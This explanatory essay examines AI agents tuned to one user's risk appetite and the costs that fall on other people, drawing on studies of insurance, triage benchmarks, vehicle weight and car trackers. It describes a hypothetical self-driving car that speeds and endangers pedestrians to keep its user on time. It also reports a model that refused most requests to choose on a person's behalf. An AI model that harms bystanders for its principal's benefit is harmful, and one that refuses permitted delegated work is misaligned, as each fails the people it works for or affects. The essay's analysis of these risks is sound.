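# When an AI agent follows one person's risk appetite and other people bear the cost

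## What does it mean to fit an AI agent to one person's attitude to risk?

A personal agent is an AI system that makes decisions or acts for one user, such as by booking a flight, moving savings or choosing an insurance plan. Most of these decisions have uncertain results, so the agent has to account for its user's risk attitude, which is how much of the average outcome the person would give up for a narrower or wider spread of outcomes. Some people pay a lot for certainty, while others would rather keep the money and accept the risk. Researchers who build systems to match a particular person's choices call this work decision-maker alignment. It deals with choices that have no agreed correct answer, so the system has to base them on the person's own traits.

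A healthy 30-year-old who doesn't worry much about money asks an agent to pick a health plan. The agent picks one with a low monthly premium and a deductible of several thousand dollars, which the patient must pay before the insurer starts paying. The plan may well be right for the user, who is the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for).

The choice also affects other people. If the user breaks a leg and can't cover the deductible, the hospital goes unpaid. That unpaid bill is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the choice and that no payment settles. A partner and children on the same plan now bear a risk they may not have wanted. The people in the more generous plan that the user turned down miss out on a cheap member of their risk pool, the group whose losses are paid from the same premiums, so their average cost is a little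 higher. The agent made no mistake in any of this, because it did what its user wanted.

### Putting a number on caution

Two people can have the same preferences and beliefs and still choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both think a new restaurant is more than twice as good as a reliable old one, but the new one takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table at 50%. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate books the old one. An assistant that had only their ratings of the restaurants and the odds of getting a table would send both to the same place.

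The standard tool for choices like this is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person. The expected utility (EU) of an action A is the utility of each possible result, multiplied by its probability and added up:

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th state of the world and uᵢ is the utility of doing A in that state. Under the theory, a person should take the action with the highest total. Only the average counts, so a fair coin flip that gains 10 units of utility or loses 1 ranks equally with one that gains 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, because both average 4.5. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would rank the two bets as equals.

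Economists usually build caution into the formula through the link between money and utility. Suppose someone has $10,000 and faces a 10% chance of an $8,400 medical bill, which would leave $1,600. The expected bill is $840, so on average this person ends up with $9,160. If utility is the square root of money, $10,000 has a utility of 100 and $1,600 has a utility of 40, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. A guaranteed 94², or $8,836, would have the same utility.

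That $8,836 is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as a given gamble. This person would therefore pay up to $1,164 for full insurance, $324 more than the expected bill. The $324 is the risk margin, the most a buyer would pay for insurance above the expected cost of their own claims. (Economists call it the risk premium, which is easy to confuse with the premium on the policy.) Someone who values every dollar equally has a risk margin of zero. If full cover costs $1,000, the first person buys it and the second declines, although both face the same risk.

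The caution comes from the square-root curve being concave, meaning that it flattens as money grows. An extra dollar is worth two and a half times as much to someone with $1,600 as to someone with $10,000, so the bad year lowers utility more than in proportion to the dollars lost.

No curve of this kind can account for all the choices people make, though. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that doesn't fit. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first preference implies that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and the second implies the opposite. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows both by adding a second function, which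 sets how much weight a person puts on the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Someone can then value every dollar equally and still be cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement might count for only 25% in their decision.

### How a system learns one person's attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any single formal theory will fit all users, or even one user all of the time, since the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They would rather have an agent learn a user's attitude to risk from data, so the choice of data matters a lot.

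The easiest method is to ask the person. Questions about particular past decisions work badly, because people forget the alternatives they turned down and best remember the surprising or unpleasant episodes. A general question works better. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked how willing people were to take risks, and the answers predicted risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs fairly well. A single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation across areas of life such as driving, health and money, so a general answer can still miss differences between areas. For example, someone who turns up late to airports may be very careful with a pension.

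Observing a user's choices avoids relying on the user's memory. An investing agent with access to a user's trading history can copy the pattern, or it can try to infer the goals behind the trades and apply them to new cases. But the record rarely includes the options the user considered and rejected, and a system can mistake haste for a preference. When there is no record, developers can start from population averages and adjust them, at some risk of stereotyping the user.

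Behavioural economists have mostly used lotteries instead. In a multiple price list, a person chooses between a safer option and a riskier one in each of a series of rows. In the best-known version, by Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A person who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier option after the fourth row, and a cautious person switches later. An agent could ask its user to make similar choices about everyday matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a travel planner that offers one itinerary of 14 or 16 hours and another of 8 or 20, with a 40% chance of the shorter time in each case. Both average 15.2 hours, so the user's choice gives some evidence of their attitude to a wider spread of travel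 times.

Hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly. Holt and Laury compared people who would actually receive their winnings with people who only imagined them, and those playing for real money were more cautious. Their caution also grew as the stakes rose, which didn't happen when the money was imaginary. Subjects typically underestimated how much they would avoid risk. If this carries over to agents, one that learned from a set-up quiz would tend to be bolder than its user and buy too little insurance. Clatterbuck and colleagues base much of their case on this one experiment with cash gambles, which doesn't show how large the effect would be for health plans or travel. They also object that the ranking of the same people from most to least cautious changes with the lottery method used, which seems at least as serious a problem.

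Each of these kinds of data suits a different way of adjusting a model. Records of behaviour suit imitation learning, which trains the model to reproduce what the person did. Self-reports suit prompting, where the user or developer puts the attitude into words ("be careful with my money"). Ratings of options suit preference modelling, where the system learns to predict the person's ratings and then picks the option with the highest predicted rating. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards imitation and prompting, because preference modelling depends on the sort of answers they trust least. In triage, a developer can also specify the attitude as a number rather than in words, by setting how many unnecessary referrals count as being as bad as one missed emergency.

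More recent evidence suggests that a person's past choices guide an AI agent slightly better than written instructions do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, another received the person's instructions, and both predicted 13 new choices by the same person. The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%. With no information about the person, the model got 65%. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder or Allais-type questions.

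The instructions people wrote were the weak point. When Ellis and Huang had the model write a description of each person from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description reached 73% accuracy. The model's descriptions averaged about 1,550 characters, compared with 239 for the human-written ones. People were also bad at judging which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants delegated to the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than chance.

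This doesn't quite contradict Clatterbuck and colleagues, because the participants' choices affected a real bonus, so they weren't purely hypothetical, and the test used more lottery choices of the same kind. The experiment didn't test whether an agent can learn from 13 lottery choices what deductible a person can tolerate, since nobody in it chose an insurance plan.

### How well do fitted systems match their targets?

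The first experiments on fitting language models to a decision-maker's traits came from military medicine and were funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios, each with choices that stand for a high or low level of some trait. Eight of the scenarios cover risk aversion, and the rest cover five other traits, including fairness and utilitarianism (saving as many people as possible). The cognitive scientist who wrote each scenario also labelled its choices, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

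Hu and colleagues fitted models by describing the target trait in the prompt and then adding a voting step. The model answered five times under a prompt for the target level and five times under a prompt for the opposite level. Each answer in the first group counted as a vote for the choice it picked, and each answer in the second group counted as a vote against. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored near 50% on both high and low targets before fitting. The prompt alone raised its score to 79.6% for high targets and 76.1% for low ones, and voting raised it further to 83.0% and 86.4%. These models are now outdated, but later work has kept the design.

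A choice scores 1 if its label matches the target and 0 if it doesn't, and the accuracy is the average of those scores. This measure leaves out a lot, as one of the published scenarios shows. Six casualties arrive at a field hospital where the decision-maker has one inexperienced assistant. The decision-maker can share the care of all six with the assistant, which gives each a moderate chance of survival. Or they can treat three personally, giving those three a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance. The second plan is labelled as high risk aversion, and the fitted model chose it.

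The label makes sense on one reading, though it looks strange at first. The scenario gives no figures, but if high, moderate and low chances of survival mean 90%, 50% and 10%, and one patient's survival doesn't affect another's, both plans save three people on average. The number of survivors has a standard deviation of about 0.7 when the decision-maker splits the patients and about 1.2 under shared care. The decision-maker gets a narrower spread of results by splitting the patients because three of them will probably die. The model gets full marks for a choice that is cautious for the decision-maker but a terrible gamble for those three.

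Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, ran newer models on the same scenarios, using software that lets a researcher swap models and target traits. On risk aversion, all four models scored 50% without a target. A model gets that score if it gives the same answer for the high and low targets, since the answer will match one of them. Prompting with a target left Llama 3.1 8B at 50.0% but raised Mistral 7B to 56.3%, Llama 3.3 70B to 62.5% and Qwen2.5 32B to 87.5%. These differences mean less than they seem to, because eight scenarios with two targets each make only 16 decisions. Each decision is worth more than six percentage points, and Mistral's improvement is a single extra match.

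Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, applied the method to insurance in a much larger test. Each question described a person's circumstances, such as family, medical history and work, and offered four options for a cost feature such as the deductible. The researchers created three synthetic decision-makers with different risk tolerances: Alex (0), Brie (0.5) and Chad (1). Every system answered 1,000 questions on behalf of each.

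One of the three systems was an older, case-based kind of AI. It looks up similar past decisions among 5,000 training questions, estimates the level of risk tolerance each option would suggest, and picks the option whose level is closest to the target. The other two were GPT-4 and GPT-5, with prompts and voting in the style of Hu and colleagues. Overall accuracy was practically the same for all three, at 0.892 for both the case-based system and GPT-4 and 0.895 for GPT-5.

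All three systems did best with Alex, the most cautious decision-maker, where they were close to perfect, second best with Chad, and worst with Brie, whose risk tolerance is moderate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were nearly perfect at both extremes, so an overall average of about 0.89 implies roughly 0.7 for Brie. The case-based system did better with her. Mainali and colleagues suspect that Brie was harder partly because it is difficult to describe moderate risk tolerance without borrowing words from the descriptions of the extremes. If so, this is an awkward weakness, because many real users are probably more like Brie than like Alex or Chad.

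Alex, Brie and Chad also never made any choices themselves. The researchers converted the original dataset's four combinations of traits into numbers and trained a small neural network to assign a level of risk tolerance to every option. An accuracy of 0.895 therefore means that GPT-5's answers matched the network's labels about nine times in ten. It doesn't measure how many people would have been happy with their plan or could have paid their bills under it.

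None of these scores measures effects on anyone else, so a system could score 100% on every test and the hospital in the opening example would still go unpaid. The 21 triage scenarios on utilitarianism are about how many patients to save, but a system earns its point for agreeing with the target, so it is rewarded for saving fewer when the target is low utilitarianism. The insurance test describes the user's family, but its score doesn't include how a high deductible affects them, and the test leaves out the other members of the risk pool.

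### The attitude a model starts with

Prompts and a person's past choices won't cover every decision an agent faces. For the rest, the model uses a default attitude to risk, which several studies have measured.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a sure number of tokens. They raised the sure number step by step to find each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. A model that goes purely by the average has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because it switches to the sure tokens somewhere between 9 and 10. The models chose for themselves in one round and for a human whose preferences they had to guess in another.

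| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Most of these models are close to neutral, and newer ones tend to be closer. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because newer models increasingly calculate the average and act on it. But Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the average on a human's behalf without anyone asking them to. The relaxed 30-year-old with the health plan would get a different starting point depending on which model the agent used.

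Models can also become more cautious as the stakes grow. When the average value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent fell from 10% below the average to 24% below it. The gap grew from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that a user has tested on small purchases could therefore be more cautious than the user expects when it handles a pension.

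Context greatly changed how much risk Claude Opus 5 took, but it hardly affected most of the other models. The exception was a request to invest a pension fund for public school teachers, which made even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious. Claude Opus 5's written explanation mentioned that the teachers had not agreed to the gamble and would have to bear the result. This is about as close as any of these tests comes to showing a model weighing the people exposed to a risk. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not give the real cause of a choice, and suggest that standard investment advice in the training data may have played a part. The later Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the requests to choose on a human's behalf when no money was involved.

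Models look more cautious under other methods. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by an average return and a standard deviation, and found all of them risk-averse, to differing degrees. The disagreement with Mikaelson and colleagues may come from the task. Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so they couldn't work anything out first, and there was no simple gamble to average. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early OpenAI models moved closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering. A model's measured risk attitude also depends partly on how the question is presented, since Buchanan and Foster's models valued an option differently when it moved to a different place in the list.

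Most of the language models tested so far do seem to have a stable attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. They asked for an estimate of the danger before asking for a decision, so that they could separate caution from seeing more danger. Five of the six models kept their place in the ranking from boldest to most cautious across the tasks, give or take one position. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so people with unusual attitudes will find fewer models that suit them without adjustment.

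A developer can change the default, sometimes without meaning to. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and it matched them precisely. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found that ordinary safety training also made models more cautious. They tuned five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and a 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The added caution persisted even when the researchers told the models to be more adventurous. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones may follow such instructions better, but the result is a reason to doubt that a sentence in a prompt will always override training.

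A cautious insurance broker passes that caution on to a few hundred clients, while a model applies its default attitude to risk to every user who doesn't specify one. Buchanan and Foster note that when many such choices are made in the same market, the default affects more than the individual user and begins to shape who gets what.

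## How does one person's choice about risk become other people's problem?

One person's choice about risk can affect other people in five ways. It can put them in physical danger, use up protection they also need, or change who remains in their risk pool. It can also leave them with a loss that the chooser can't pay or doesn't have to pay. And when many people make the same choice, their losses can happen at the same time and overwhelm whoever was supposed to absorb them.

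Bold people put others at risk, but so do cautious people, because one way to become safer is to make somebody else less safe.

| Route | A cautious person | A bold person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct danger | Buys a heavy car that protects its occupants and crushes smaller ones | Drives fast on worn brakes |
| Scarce protection | Goes to the emergency department with a minor symptom | Hikes into a storm and ties up the rescue team |
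| Risk pool | Expects large claims and joins the most generous plan | Is healthy and leaves the pool to save money |
| Backstop | Moves savings out of creditors' reach | Goes without insurance and can't pay the hospital |
| Failing together | Sells at the first bad news, like everyone else | Borrows to buy what everyone else is buying |

### Danger to people nearby

Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a traveller who is very averse to the risk of being late. The traveller's self-driving car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, so it speeds. This reduces the risk of being late but recklessly increases other risks, including the risk of injuring other people.

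Suppose speeding cuts the traveller's chance of being late from 10% to 2%, and they would pay $1,000 to avoid being late. Speeding is then worth $80 to them. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. The US Department of Transportation has valued a life at $5.8 million (in 2008 dollars) when assessing safety measures. At that value, the added danger costs $580. An agent that counts only the traveller's punctuality leaves out the $580 and speeds, even though the added danger outweighs the benefit.

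Clatterbuck and colleagues class this as misalignment because the car pursues the right goal by bad means. The traveller would probably object too, if only out of fear of a crash, but that objection covers only part of the danger. Someone inside a well-built car has less to fear from a collision than a pedestrian does, so matching the car more closely to the traveller's preferences would slow it only until the traveller's own risk was acceptable to them.

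Bold drivers can also force risk on cautious ones. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, and cautious drivers speed up too because it is dangerous to drive much slower than the surrounding cars. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if many agents with a large appetite for risk entered a market, anyone who wanted to take part might similarly have to accept more risk than they liked.

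Heavy cars provide much better evidence on how danger moves from one person to another. In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) used more than ten million police accident reports from eight US states between 1989 and 2008. The reports often included each vehicle's identification number, which gave its weight. Anderson and Auffhammer estimated how the chance of a death in the struck vehicle changed with the weight of both vehicles, allowing for differences between drivers and accidents. When the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier (about as much as the Honda Civic had gained since 1981), a death in the struck vehicle was 40% to 50% more likely and a serious injury was 17% to 20% more likely.

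Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in the working-paper version of the study, tested in three ways whether people who buy heavy cars just have worse accidents. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, their weight didn't predict deaths. The estimates also held up after allowing for each vehicle's make and model, and when the only differences in weight came from the number of people on board. If anything, the estimates are probably too low, because they only cover what happens once two vehicles have collided. Earlier research had found SUVs, pickups and minivans 13% to 45% more likely than cars to be in such a collision, though careless drivers may also be more likely to buy them.

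Extra vehicle weight protected a vehicle's own occupants about as much as it endangered other people, and collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones. So if every driver buys a heavier vehicle for protection, nobody ends up safer and everyone pays for more steel and fuel. Anderson and Auffhammer compare this to a stadium where everyone stands up, which leaves them all less comfortable with no better view. They estimate the cost to other people at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle. That estimate depends on a demanding baseline, a fleet of tiny cars weighing 1,850 pounds each.

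Among newer vehicles, the trade is not even. In *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, compared driver deaths in crashes between two vehicles that were one to four years old. For cars lighter than the 4,000-pound average, an extra 500 pounds was associated with 17 fewer deaths among their own drivers per million registered vehicles a year, and at most one more death in the other car. For pickups heavier than the average, the same increase was associated with at most one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more in the other car.

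Part of the reason is that airbags and other protection have improved, so extra weight adds less. Manufacturers have also redesigned the front ends of SUVs and pickups to meet a car's crumple zone instead of riding over it. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV weighing over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22, the difference had fallen to 20%. IIHS counted deaths per registered vehicle, not per collision, so some of the pattern may come from who drives heavy pickups and how far they drive.

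If the pattern is right, an agent shopping for a cautious user can make them meaningfully safer, with little added danger to anyone else, by choosing a 3,500-pound car over a 3,000-pound one. Going from a 4,500-pound pickup to a 5,500-pound one would add almost no safety, so a well-informed agent would advise against it for the user's own sake. Better information can prevent this kind of harm, where the caution is mistaken, but it can't do much about protection that works by shifting the danger to other people.

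### Protection that thieves can and can't see

The effect of a precaution against theft can depend heavily on one detail, such as whether thieves can see it. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. After a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. In the United States nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has one, so the device makes stealing cars in general riskier but doesn't make its owner's car less likely to be stolen. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of taking in at least one car with a tracker, and the signal can lead the police to the workshop.

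*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examines 57 large US cities from 1981 to 1994. Car theft fell sharply in the cities where Lojack, a car tracker, became available during that period, while other crime hardly changed. An NBER summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that every three trackers installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. That is a large effect for a device in so few cars, and other changes in those cities may have contributed to it.

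The owner of a car tracker gets less than 10% of its total benefit, mostly by recovering a stolen car sooner and in better condition. An owner with theft insurance gets even less, because the insurer bears most of the loss. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more tracker was 15 times its cost. An agent that weighed only its user's share of that benefit could still easily advise against buying one.

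In Mexico the same device had a very different effect on other people. Ford agreed to install Lojack free in certain models, eventually nine, in four states. Its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each model's theft risk in each state before and after the programme began.

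Thefts of the cars protected by Lojack fell by 48%, or 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52%, or 22 a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts had moved to those states. In the nearest third of them, the risk of theft rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, which makes sense if thieves were supplying spare parts, because someone who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another make.

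Because a before-and-after comparison can mistake a national trend for an effect of the programme, Gonzalez-Navarro ran a second analysis with the most distant states as the comparison group. The estimated rise in thefts in the unprotected states was the same. Total thefts still fell, so the programme did more good than harm. But Ford charged the same price everywhere, and buyers in the unprotected states got no tracker and a higher chance of having their car stolen.

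An agent that serves only a cautious car owner makes two choices that are wrong for everyone else. It prefers protection that thieves can see, because that keeps them away from the owner's car, and it undervalues hidden protection, which keeps them away from everyone's cars.

Protecting one person can also leave less protection for others. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the Argentine government posted police around the clock on blocks with Jewish institutions. An early study found that a full-time officer cut car theft on a block by about 75%. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, re-examined the case and drew attention to the police who had moved from unprotected blocks to protected ones. If thefts rose on the blocks that lost officers, residents there bore part of the burden of protecting the others, and comparing the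 two groups made the guarded blocks look safer than they were. The same problem arises in emergency departments, where a worried patient can lengthen the wait for a sicker one.

### Losses that the chooser doesn't pay

American hospitals must give emergency care to people without insurance, so they bear some of the risk when a person goes without cover. *Hospitals as Insurers of Last Resort* (Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo, 2018) estimates from previously confidential hospital accounts that each additional uninsured person cost hospitals about $800 a year. Hospitals' profit margins fell as the number of uninsured people rose, which suggests that they couldn't pass the whole cost on to their staff or to insured patients. When a hospital closed, the cost of unpaid care rose at nearby hospitals.

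The $800 is an average for uninsured people, many of whom go without cover because they can't afford it, not because they're comfortable with risk. A healthy 30-year-old whose agent recommends going uninsured probably costs hospitals less, and one with a high deductible probably less still. Taxpayers also bear some of the cost of one person's choice, because state and federal programmes make extra payments to hospitals. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2026) found that these payments greatly reduce the swings in hospital profits without eliminating them.

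A backstop also changes what is sensible for the person choosing. The cautious person in the earlier example has $10,000, and their utility is the square root of money. If the possible medical bill rises from $8,400 to $50,000 and its chance stays at 10%, the expected bill is $5,000. But they can't lose more than the $10,000 they have. Without insurance, their expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, the same as for a guaranteed $8,100. They would therefore pay at most $1,900 for full insurance, but an insurer charging less than $5,000 would lose money on average.

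An agent that perfectly modeled this person's caution would turn the insurance down, leaving the hospital with an expected loss of $4,000 (a 10% chance of $40,000 unpaid). Economists call this limited liability, because any loss beyond what a person owns falls on someone else. Bankruptcy law also lets people keep some of their property, which makes insurance even less attractive to them. Limited liability can therefore make a very cautious person choose as a gambler would, and measuring the user's attitude to risk more accurately would not fix this.

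The law doesn't make people pay for the danger their heavy cars pose to others. Anderson and Auffhammer point out that a driver is liable for a death only if they were negligent, and most negligent drivers couldn't cover the cost anyway. The government used $5.8 million as the value of a life, but only 7% of US families had a net worth above even $1 million in 2001. Compulsory insurance adds little. In 2010, 44 states required drivers to carry $25,000 or less in cover for each person injured, and Florida and New Hampshire required none. Drivers are more likely to pay for the danger of disabling injuries, through their premiums, because one estimate put the cost of these injuries at $214,000 each, which many drivers' policies could plausibly cover.

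Any backstop can cover scattered losses more easily than simultaneous ones. A hospital can absorb a few unpaid bills a week, but it may not survive a year in which thousands of patients default. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of the harm that many fast, correlated automated systems can cause, even when no single trade would have caused trouble.

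### When does a higher price do real harm?

Some costs to other people are only transfers. Suppose an agent that finds flats very quickly outbids other renters, and the rent on similar flats rises from $1,500 to $1,600 a month. The next tenant pays an extra $100 a month, which goes to the landlord. This may well be unfair, and Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that such agents will widen inequality if richer people have more access to them. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality. In a textbook market, where everyone has the relevant information and can insure against every risk, the gains and losses from such effects cancel out.

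Real insurance markets are far from the textbook model, in which people can buy cover against every event that might affect them. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, argued that price effects matter when people can't buy such cover. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, gave a general framework for separating the price effects that cancel out from those that don't. They showed that when information is imperfect, a tax could almost always make someone better off without making anyone worse off, even if the policymaker has the same gaps in information as the market. Market outcomes are therefore rarely constrained Pareto optima, which are outcomes that no such policy could improve.

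The person with the $8,400 bill shows why prices can do real harm in insurance. Their expected claims were $840, and they would pay up to $1,164 for full cover. If the insurer could see each buyer's risk, it could charge them about $840 whatever anyone else did. Because it can't, it bases the price on the average claim in the pool, which rises when healthy members leave. If the price rises to $1,000, this person still buys, and the extra money replaces what the departed members used to contribute. At $1,200 they drop out. They lose cover that was worth $324 more to them than it cost to provide, and no insurer, hospital or other member gains that $324.

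Even where such a tax exists, it may not help much, and a government may get it wrong. The size of the loss depends on how many people drop their cover when the price rises and how much they valued it. Only data from real markets can show this.

The distinction between a transfer and a loss also applies to some of the other cases. An unpaid hospital bill is mostly a transfer at first, since the treatment uses the same staff and supplies whoever pays for it. It becomes a loss if the hospital cuts services that patients valued above their cost. Waiting is a loss from the start, because nobody gains the hour a patient spends in a queue.

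Price effects can also benefit other people. A healthy person who buys generous insurance out of caution lowers the average claim, and may keep the price low enough for someone else to stay insured.

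## Who pays when triage serves one patient's fears?

Everyone in an emergency department shares the same staff and beds. If a chatbot sends in a worried person who turns out to have heartburn, that person loses an evening, and someone having a heart attack may wait longer for urgent care. If it tells a person having a heart attack to rest at home, that person may die. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and anyone who does it with imperfect information will make some mistakes of both kinds. An agent that works for one patient has much less reason to avoid unnecessary visits, because the delays harm other patients.

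Triage advice is also easier to score than how well a model matches a person's risk attitude. In most of the studies below, physicians decided in advance how urgent each case was, so researchers can count how often the advice was too urgent and how often it was not urgent enough.

### How likely does an emergency have to be?

A triage decision combines the probability that the patient needs emergency care with a value judgement about how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. That number is the cost ratio, k. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that two clinicians can agree on the probability and still give opposite advice because they use different ratios.

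The ratio determines how likely an emergency has to be before a referral is worthwhile. Count an unnecessary referral as a cost of 1 and a missed emergency as a cost of k, and let p be the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient in has an average cost of 1 − p, because that is the chance that the trip is unnecessary. Keeping the patient at home has an average cost of pk. So referral is better when

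pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

If both mistakes are equally bad (k = 1), the threshold is 50%. It falls to 16.7% when k is 5 and to 9.1% when k is 10.

Even a patient who doesn't mind risk would have a high cost ratio, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting an evening. Fear raises the ratio further, and so does the fact that the patient bears only part of the burden of an unnecessary trip. Suppose a patient thinks a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as the bother of a pointless trip. Their own threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Now suppose the trip also makes other patients wait longer, and that this burden is four times the bother to the patient. The total burden of a pointless trip is then five times what the patient bears, so the ratio falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%. With these made-up numbers, an agent that counts only its user's burden will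 send in people whose chance of an emergency is between 1% and 4.8%, and on average those trips do more harm than good.

The right ratio also depends on how much spare capacity the health system has. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under different sets of penalties. In a system that can take any number of referrals, a model loses 50 points for treating an emergency locally and only a few for an unnecessary referral. In a system whose large hospitals are nearly full, it loses 8 points for an unnecessary referral, and the penalty for a missed emergency is only moderate. The same answers could therefore score well under one set of penalties and badly under the other.

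### What ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health, including how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios. Each came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In each of the 960 resulting responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

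Three physicians judged that half the cases had a single correct answer. In 64 responses to those cases, the patient needed the emergency department. ChatGPT Health recommended it in 31 of them and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in the other 33 (52%). In another 128 responses, the patient could safely have stayed at home, but ChatGPT Health recommended more care than needed in 83 of them, usually an ordinary appointment. It recommended the emergency department in none of the 128.

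The 52% miss rate comes from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 asthma responses, which accounted for most of the 33 misses. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed none of 128 emergencies. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health handled one sort of asthma attack alarmingly badly, but not that it would miss half of all emergencies.

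ChatGPT Health also leaned towards waiting in borderline cases. When the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours, it chose the doctor's visit 73% of the time. When family or friends played down the symptoms, its advice in these cases changed 13% of the time, compared with 3% otherwise.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design misrepresented how the product performs in real life. Medical Economics reported the company's argument that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The objection is reasonable, because the test forces a single answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients often leave things out, so the product is unlikely to do better with them than with cases written by clinicians.

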